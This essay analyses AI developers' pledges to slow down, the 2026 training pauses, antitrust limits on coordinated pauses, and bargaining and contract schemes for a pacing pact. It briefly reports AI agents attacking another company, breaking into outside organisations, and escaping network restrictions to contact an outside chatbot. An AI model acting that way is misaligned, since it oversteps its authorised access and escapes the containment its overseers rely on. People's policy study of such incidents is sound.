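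In the clearest case so far, Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei gives no figures on recruitment, and he runs Anthropic, whose strategy the theory justifies.

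Setting an example can also speed up the race. Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In thezvi's view, even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed, and the trade-off is a bad one because Anthropic's pursuit of the lead draws others into racing for superintelligence too. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

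### Promises that depend on others

Anthropic has made the second kind of pledge as well. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone only changes who is in front, and that everyone may be less safe if the least careful developers catch up.

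A conditional promise doesn't constrain a developer while others are racing, so all five developers could make one and keep racing without breaking their word. The promises may still help in a stag hunt, by making each developer more confident that the others will cooperate, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by racing even if it trusts the others. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

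In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow, but some may have seen no reason to stop. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

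OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define such a project, so OpenAI could always find that no rival qualified.

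### Escape clauses

Company safety policies often contain a different condition, which lets the company relax its promise if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk.

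That reasoning is sound only for some kinds of harm. It holds in the stag hunt variant of the example, where later racers add no harm, but in the original example each developer that holds back makes the public better off.

An escape clause can also deter carelessness, because rivals can expect to lose their lead if they are careless. But the company itself judges whether a rival has been careless, which it does not do under the grim trigger, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to decide that one has. If all five developers have such clauses, they can all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

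In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, February 2026). Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In November, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The remaining promise will therefore seldom apply unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

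### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which promised, among other things, to test their systems before release and to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these promises in a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study used public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well would still have scored badly if it had not described how.

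At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise. Each would publish a framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues later gave twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35% of the available marks. These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies followed them. A company could fully comply with a weak framework, because it wrote the framework itself and chose the level of risk at which it would have to stop.

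### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks in August. Axios reported the pause on 18 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

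In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators, an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and an effort by those countries' governments to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI within three hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. They had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the call was either a bid for regulatory capture (bending a regulator to serve the firms it regulates)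 or an election trick.

OpenAI paused again later that month. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past its network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

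On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", though he had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax earlier that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

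Anthropic took its largest voluntary step in November, when it postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend), and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, but smaller-scale internal research continued.

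A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes shared safety standards, so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones, and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It names no body to enforce them, and it describes continued work on smarter AI as imperative.

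### What the restraint cost

The steps differ in how much the companies gave up and in what they could hope to gain.

| Step | Cost to the company | Private reason for taking it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training | Its own agents had attacked another company |
| Endorsements of 12 September | None | Might head off stricter laws |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training time and a planned release | An agent had evaded its restrictions |
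| White House Accord | None that anyone can enforce | Might head off stricter laws |
| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks before pretraining | Protects its weights from theft and supports its reputation |

OpenAI's pauses were costly, but they are weak evidence that pledges work. A company that has lost control of its agents faces lawsuits, investigations and danger to its own systems. In the example's terms, it may now expect to bear more than 10 of the harm that racing causes, in which case it stops racing no matter what its rivals do.

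Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a developer made no progress for six weeks, its rivals' systems would become able to complete tasks about 27% longer than before. Over two weeks, the increase would be about 8%. Anthropic probably lost less ground than this because its other research continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

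None of these pauses visibly led a rival to slow down. Anthropic paused in August after incidents of its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful report on Amodei's second essay. Hassabis had already endorsed pacing by then, and OpenAI had already paused. Google may still have slowed the training of later models without outsiders being able to see it. It cannot have been responding to Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic did not make that public until 30 November.

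Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse a common slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, which suggests that developers sometimes show restraint without a pledge. His argument does not cover harm to people who are not customers.

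The companies had other reasons to speak as they did. Berkowitz suggests that a public show of caution may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on others' terms, with congressional elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News, and announced its delay eleven days later. None of this proves the companies were insincere, but a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown if it expects a harsher law otherwise.

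### Sanctions among peers

A pledge could be stronger if its signatories punished anyone who broke it. Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira modelled this in a 2022 paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers in their model compete for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances slowly, while an unsafe one advances faster but may suffer a disaster. Before the race, developers choose whether to agree to act safely. Those who agree and then act unsafely face a sanction from their peers or from an institution. Successful strategies spread by imitation.

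Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments backed by sanctions with a rule that punishes every risky developer. The rule helps when the danger is high, but it also suppresses fast development when the danger is so low that society would gain from speed. The voluntary commitments produce good outcomes in both cases, because developers can decline to commit when caution is not worth the lost speed.

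Whether peers can deter a breach depends largely on whether they can see it and will accept a loss to punish it. In the five-developer example, four peers can deter a racer if each imposes a penalty of more than 1.5, because the total then exceeds the racer's gain of 6. If punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, each peer would rather leave it to the other three, so the free-riding problem shifts from safety to punishment. Sanctions for broken promises therefore solve the problem of compliance but not participation, because a developer that never signs can race without a penalty.

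The Accord has no such sanctions. AI companies could add some, for example by refusing to share security information or computing power with a company that broke its commitments. But rivals may break competition law if they jointly refuse to deal with a competitor or agree to slow down.

### A pause as a restriction of output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition (antitrust) statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning regardless of the justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has exactly this form, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

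Courts may not accept safety as a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction.

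The wording of an agreement can matter a great deal under antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The first looks like a restriction of output and the second like a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown when they could have proposed common safety procedures and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a larger legitimate collaboration.

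Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume when the models meet defined safety thresholds. The scheme has several versions, and Felstead's assessment of their exposure to antitrust law shows how much the design matters. The last row of the table below gives his view of a pause required by statute.

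| Version | Why a developer pauses | Exposure under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every company's models and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised its competitors | High, with a risk of automatic illegality |
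| Legal requirement | A statute orders it to | Largely none |

A serious agreement between companies to pause AI development needs notification, monitoring and penalties to deter cheating, but a plaintiff could cite those same terms as proof of an illegal conspiracy. A company that slows down alone, and speeds up again if it sees its rivals racing, avoids making an agreement but has no right to inspect those rivals.

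Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe treble damages, three times the loss they caused. If all five developers pace under a pact and each one's customers prove a loss of 4, each developer owes 12, more than the 10 it gains when all five pace instead of racing. With a 50% chance of losing in court, each would expect to pay 6 and keep only 4 of the gain.

### The September lawsuit

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after the four leaders' statements. As Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies agreed to a slowdown that would reduce the value of the subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down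 on its own, but they call an agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement includes the public exchange of 12 September and the July petition in which AI employees described the pressure not to slow down alone. They will have to show that posts such as Musk's "Dario is right" amount to an agreement, which seems hard when the companies had not agreed on a speed or a date. If they succeed, companies could no longer safely exchange even the conditional promises that might be enough in a stag hunt.

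### What American officials said

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The companies may have wanted more than that, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

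Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September. Speaking for himself, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, they were asking for barriers to keep out new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

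Stanley Woodward, who leads the Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that two former officials also saw no need for an antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said the law did not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety.

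These officials were mostly talking about a different kind of cooperation from the one Amodei wants. Woodward's model was a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures and defensive measures. The agencies distinguished this from information about prices, output and strategic plans. Companies could probably exchange reports of dangerous model behaviour on the same basis. As Mondaq notes, the statement does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

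Guidance from officials would also give only partial protection. An agency can say which cases it will not bring, but it cannot prevent suits by state attorneys general or private suits like the one in September.

### For and against an exemption

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that fear of a lawsuit can prevent even lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because working on them together would have attracted regulators' attention. The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in December 2024 when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

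Congress has given partial protection from antitrust law before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. However, it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow restrictions tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, under a process that is public, limited in time and open to review. A 2015 law already exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats.

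Opponents fear that a safety pact would become a cartel. According to Clubic, several European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could similarly agree on a safety standard that none would exceed. The race to the top would then stop at that standard, since no company could win recruits or customers by being more careful than the rest.

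Smaller companies worry that the leaders would write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The danger is real, even though Cohere competes with the companies it criticises. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global. The same objection applies to any pact that American antitrust law could exempt.

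Members of a pacing pact and members of a price-fixing cartel can both profit from their agreement, so the two must be distinguished by their effect on everyone else. In the five-developer example, all five developers are 10 better off when they pace together. The effect on others depends on how much harm the pact prevents and how much benefit it delays, and a court applying the rule of reason would have to estimate both. An exemption limited to pauses triggered by a failed safety test would make this easier, because the companies would have to identify a particular danger before they stopped and show that they had dealt with it before they resumed.

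## Bargains, side payments and conditional contracts

If antitrust law allowed it, the five developers could sign a binding pact and pay one another to join. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will deal with harmful externalities themselves. In the five-developer example, a developer that stops racing gives up 6, while the other four and the public avoid a combined harm of 36. Any payment between 6 and 36 would leave everyone better off. If the law instead gave the others a right to be free of the harm, the developer would have to buy their permission for at least 36, far more than the 6 it gains from racing. The developer stops racing in both cases, and the law determines only whether it is paid to stop.

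This is the Coase theorem. It usually comes with three conditions: the law defines and enforces everyone's rights, the parties know all the relevant facts, and bargaining costs nothing. Economists call the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing a deal "transaction costs". The theorem has no agreed form, and according to Medema (2020), some economists accept versions that others consider demonstrably false.

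### Staying out of the pact

A bargain is fully voluntary only if the parties are also free not to take part. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, model this in two stages. Each party first decides alone whether to participate, and the participants then bargain with one another. Outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

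The same two stages apply to the five developers. Suppose those who join a pact do whatever is best for its members as a group. If a pact of *m* developers paces, each member gives up 10 and avoids a harm of 4*m*, so members gain from pacing only if the pact has at least three of them. If the pact is smaller, all five developers race.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
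|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8 | 2 | −10 |
| 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 6 |

With three members, none gains by leaving, because the other two would go back to racing. With four or five, each member gains 6 by leaving, because the rest would still pace. Three developers therefore pace and two race. The public loses 40 instead of 100, and the developers together lose 20 instead of 50.

Even this result requires the developers to agree on which two stay out, and each would rather stay out and get 2 than join and get −8. If they cannot agree and each joins at random, the equilibrium probability of joining is about 31%, and a pact of three or more forms only about 18% of the time. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since one developer joining alone changes nothing.

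People may cooperate more than this theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran experiments on Dixit and Olson's game. Their participants fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted.

The three members could also pay the outsiders to stop. Each outsider needs at least 6, and the members save 12 when it stops. If the members pay each of the two outsiders 6, all five developers pace, and each member ends at −4 and each outsider at 6. But a developer that expects such an offer has even more reason to stay out.

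A pact of three may achieve little if one racer is enough to cause disaster. If the developers' own payoffs stay the same but the public loses the whole 100 as soon as anyone races, three developers still pace and two still race, and the public is no better off than without a pact. If the developers also bear the full harm from a single racer, as in the stag hunt, a pact of three or four is useless to its members, but a pact of five is stable because a member that leaves sees its payoff fall from 0 to −10.

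Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, describes how renegotiation could restore full participation. In his model, the parties renegotiate any contract that leaves somebody out. If the talks are unlikely to break down, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. An outsider cannot count on a partial pact lasting, which weakens the reason to stay out. The model fits AI less well if developers keep the capability they gain while the talks continue, or if a disaster could happen before the last developer joins.

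### Why large groups fail

The Coase theorem also assumes that the parties know what an agreement is worth to one another. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person knows only their own gain or loss. If these gains and losses are independent, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

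People who would gain a lot can pay less by claiming to gain a little. Suppose a pause in development costs 1.5 per person, and each person is equally likely to value it at 1 or 3. People who report a value of 1 pay 1, and those who report 3 split the remaining cost.

With two people, the pause is worth buying unless both value it at 1. Someone who values it at 3 gains 1.25 on average by being honest and only 1 by reporting a value of 1, because the false report prevents the deal half the time. With five people, the pause is worth buying if at least two value it at 3, which happens 81% of the time. But being honest is the better choice only if the group requires at least three people to report a value of 3, which lowers the chance of a deal to 50%.

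In a group of a million, a person who values the pause at 3 would pay about 2 if they reported honestly and 1 if they didn't. A single report has almost no effect on the decision, so everyone reports 1. The group raises only two-thirds of the cost, so there is no pause.

Five developers would lose some good deals this way, but not all. Because they read the same research, their valuations are not independent, and each can partly infer the others'. The public is in a much worse position. In the five-developer example, it could avoid a loss of 100 by paying the developers a little over 30, but millions of people would have to contribute, and each would be tempted to free ride. Voluntary funding works better when the provider can exclude people who do not pay, as with a toll bridge, but no one can be excluded from protection against a common disaster. A private bargain over AI would therefore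 tend to reflect the developers' losses and leave out most of the public's.

### Contracts that bind only if enough others sign

A developer may refuse to join a pact because it fears slowing down while others race ahead. An assurance contract removes this fear by binding its signers only if enough others sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. If the mayor starts work only when enough people have volunteered, nobody works in vain, but each person still prefers to leave the work to others. If the mayor starts only when everyone has volunteered, nobody can free ride, because a single refusal stops the work and the town floods.

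If a contract binds the five developers only when all of them sign, each gets 0 if they all sign and −10 otherwise. However, a developer that expects a rival to refuse gains nothing by signing. Of the 32 combinations of signing and refusing, 27 are equilibria, and all five developers race in 26 of those.

To prevent this, Tabarrok proposes a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays the signers a bonus if too few others sign. Suppose a foundation promises to pay each signer 1 if fewer than five developers sign. A developer that signs gets −9 instead of −10 if any rival refuses, and 0 instead of −10 if every rival signs. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all five sign and the foundation pays nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods.

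This solution works only if the developers don't replace a failed contract with a new one. If one developer refuses to sign, the other four get −4 by pacing together and −10 by racing, so they do better by signing a new contract without it. A developer that foresees this can refuse and get 6. To prevent this, the four would have to commit in advance to racing if the fifth stayed out, which would be a strange promise for companies worried about safety.

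The bonus also fails to persuade a developer that sees little danger. If a developer thinks each racer does it a harm of only 1, it expects a payoff of 5 when all five race and 0 when all five pace. It will therefore sign to collect the bonus if it thinks another developer will refuse, but it will refuse if its own signature would complete the contract.

When many people have private valuations of a good, a sponsor can raise only a very small share of its total value to them. Tabarrok considers people whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the contract that earns the sponsor most succeeds only about half the time. His formula gives an expected profit of about 2 from 100 people, or 4% of the roughly 50 that the good is worth to them in total. With 10,000 people, the expected profit is about 20, or 0.4% of roughly 5,000. An online post,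 *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money unless the sponsor can find many people who value the good above some minimum. Finding such participants is easier with five known companies than with the public.

### Sharing profits and paying developers to stop

Developers could instead agree to share what they gain from racing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) lists the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, as a possible remedy and describes it as an equal split of gains between leader and follower. In the five-developer example, a developer that split its gain of 10 equally among all five would keep 2 and still bear 4 of the harm, so it would rather pace. It will pace whenever it has to give away more than 60% of the gain, to rivals or to the public.

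Profit-sharing makes a pact easier to keep, because members no longer gain by racing in secret unless they can also hide the profits. It does not make them more willing to join. Three members would each keep a third of their gain, or 3.3, and would pace, while two would each keep half, or 5, and would race. Three of the five therefore join, as with an ordinary pact. A clause that applies only after somebody has won may also be hard to enforce, since a company with a decisive lead could refuse to pay. Profit-sharing also has little effect on a state or a founder who wants power more than money.

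Somebody outside the industry could pay developers to stop. If the public paid each of the five developers 7 to pace, it would spend 35 and avoid a loss of 100. But a company with no plans to build advanced AI would then have a reason to start, provided it could become a credible threat for less than 7. If 15 companies claimed the payment, the public would spend 105, more than the 100 it would have lost without the offer.

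If the public announced that it would pay only the original five, newcomers might not believe it. Once a newcomer has built its data centres and is ready to race, the public loses 20 if it refuses to pay and 7 if it gives in. The payments would also have to continue with every generation of models, because a developer could otherwise take the money and start racing again.

### The matchmaker proposal

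Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that would pair AI companies that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. The scheme would need neither coercion nor a permanent outside budget. Kapelko accepts that deals between developers speed up the race, but aims to speed up safety research more.

The proposal builds on a race model from a 2025 working paper by Tan. Companies choose when to release AGI, whose value *V* varies over time. The first to release it pays a fixed cost *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the market. The release is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research beforehand. If it is unsafe, both suffer damage *D*. The expected payoffs are:

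- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). The damage doesn't affect this condition because both companies suffer it whoever goes first. But the leader expects a profit only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). When *V* lies between these two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "Suicide Region", companies race to release a system even though they expect a loss.

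Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 200, *S* is 0.2 and π is 0.9. The companies start racing to release when *V* reaches 18.5, but release is profitable only when *V* is above 41.7. If *V* is 30, the leader expects a payoff of −8.4 and the follower −14.6. Each company wants to lead because leading loses less than following, although both would get 0 if neither released anything. Safety research could eliminate the range in which companies race at a loss by raising π to about 0.983.

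Kapelko sets the matchmaker's fee equal to the extra expected damage that each deal causes by bringing release forward. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge. The fee is λ(1 − π)*D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ, where λ is the speed of safety research, μ is the growth rate of *V*, and *k* is the factor by which a deal multiplies the two companies' combined value.

A company will join only if the fee is lower than both the expense of arranging the same deal directly and the gain from the deal. Kapelko argues that large companies would meet both conditions "with substantial margin" at moderate fees. However, the fee rises in proportion to *D* and the gain does not, so a moderate fee is too low when the danger is great.

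To continue the illustration, suppose each company is worth 15, so the race to release has not yet begun. Safety research lasts one year, so λ is about 2.3, and *V* grows at 50% a year. A deal that adds 10% to the companies' combined value brings them 3, but the fee is about 18, so they turn it down. A more productive deal would not help, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. The companies would join only once each was worth about 92, long after release had become profitable anyway. At a value of 15, they would join only if *D* were below about 33, and then there would be no Suicide Region to close. The scheme can work with other figures, but companies become less likely to join as the danger increases.

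The argument against direct deals is also incomplete. Kapelko assumes that arranging one costs more than some fraction of the gain and concludes that companies would lose money on it. But they would lose money only if the cost exceeded the whole gain. Otherwise, they can share resources without the matchmaker and pay nothing towards safety. Kapelko replies that the matchmaker would exclude them from future deals, but companies lose nothing by being excluded if the fee is higher than the gain.

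In the model, a company that stays out altogether gets a payoff of zero. In practice, an outsider would benefit from the safety research that others had paid for, as in Dixit and Olson's game. It might also face faster rivals, which would be a reason to join, but companies would then be joining to keep up in the race.

Kapelko warns that some alignment research also makes AI more capable, and that if too much of the matchmaker's spending does this, no number of deals can make safety win the race. Even without this effect, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the region only by a factor of about 1.4 when safety research starts out slow. Kapelko also argues that the fee would keep up with AI progress because it would rise with the companies' value, but the fee formula does not include their value, and faster growth lowers the fee.

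### Can AI make bargaining cheap enough?

Some writers expect AI to greatly reduce the transaction costs that stop people from making deals. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of digital markets, says AI agents are poised to reduce them dramatically by searching, negotiating and transacting for their owners. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that a secure AI intermediary could also handle information that the parties are unwilling to show one another. For instance, rival developers could tell it privately what kind of pause they would accept, and learn only whether a deal was possible.

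Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, develops the idea furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one example, a delivery truck's AI agent sees that a street's residents charge a high price for diesel fumes, and either pays them or takes another route. Thousands of residents who could never have organised themselves could also quote a factory a joint price within moments.

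These tools would help with some of the obstacles to a pact more than others.

| Obstacle | Cost of transacting or incentive? | What cheap AI bargaining could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding terms that suit everyone | Cost | Remove most of it |
| Fear of revealing secrets during talks | Cost | Reduce it, if everyone trusts the intermediary |
| Checking that rivals are pacing | Mostly cost | Reduce it, if rivals allow access |
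| Understating what a pause is worth | Incentive | Little, unless AI can reveal people's true valuations |
| Staying out while others pace | Incentive | Nothing |
| Holding out for payment | Incentive | Nothing, and claims may become easier to make |

The calculation in which three of five developers pace assumes that bargaining is free, so better negotiators could help the developers reach that result but not improve on it. Each of the three members is only 2 better off than if the pact collapsed, so a negotiating cost of more than 2 each would prevent it. Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs prevent efficient participation in their model. But lower bargaining costs also make it easier for four developers to replace a failed five-party contract, so a developer risks less by refusing to sign.

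Krier recognises that people may hold out for absurd prices. He suggests that neighbours facing a developer could form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and all receive the same price. He thinks they would gain nothing by exaggerating and would only risk losing the deal. But if every neighbour must consent, the common price has to be at least as high as the highest figure entered, so whoever enters that figure can raise their own payment by exaggerating. His other safeguards include a tax on the price each person claims and a requirement that those who veto a project compensate the people who lose by it. These could work, but somebody would need the power to impose them on people who did not agree.

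AI might help more with private valuations. If agents could reliably show what a pause was worth to each person, nobody could understate it, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result would no longer apply. But an agent that served only its owner would have no reason to reveal that value, and people who valued a pause highly would have a reason to avoid agents that revealed it.

### Commitments written in code

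Cryptography could make promises harder to break. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that makes payments automatically when set conditions are met. Each of the five developers could deposit 7 in such a contract and lose the deposit if it raced. Racing would then bring 6 and cost 7, so every developer that had made a deposit would pace. The contract would bind these developers without a court, but no developer would have to make a deposit.

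The program would also need accurate information about whether a developer had raced. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that a commitment can be credible while the information fed into it is false. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computer ran a particular model as claimed, but at the time, generating them made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, run 10 to 20 times slower. A proof about one computation also cannot rule out that a company is training another model in a different building.

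The cheaper method is to assume that people are complying, watch for breaches and punish them afterwards. Sun and colleagues consider this inadequate when a single breach can bring an enormous reward, and cite incidents on existing systems that caused losses of $20 million. A developer that expected a decisive lead in AI would have far more to gain from breaking the agreement, even if it forfeited its deposit.

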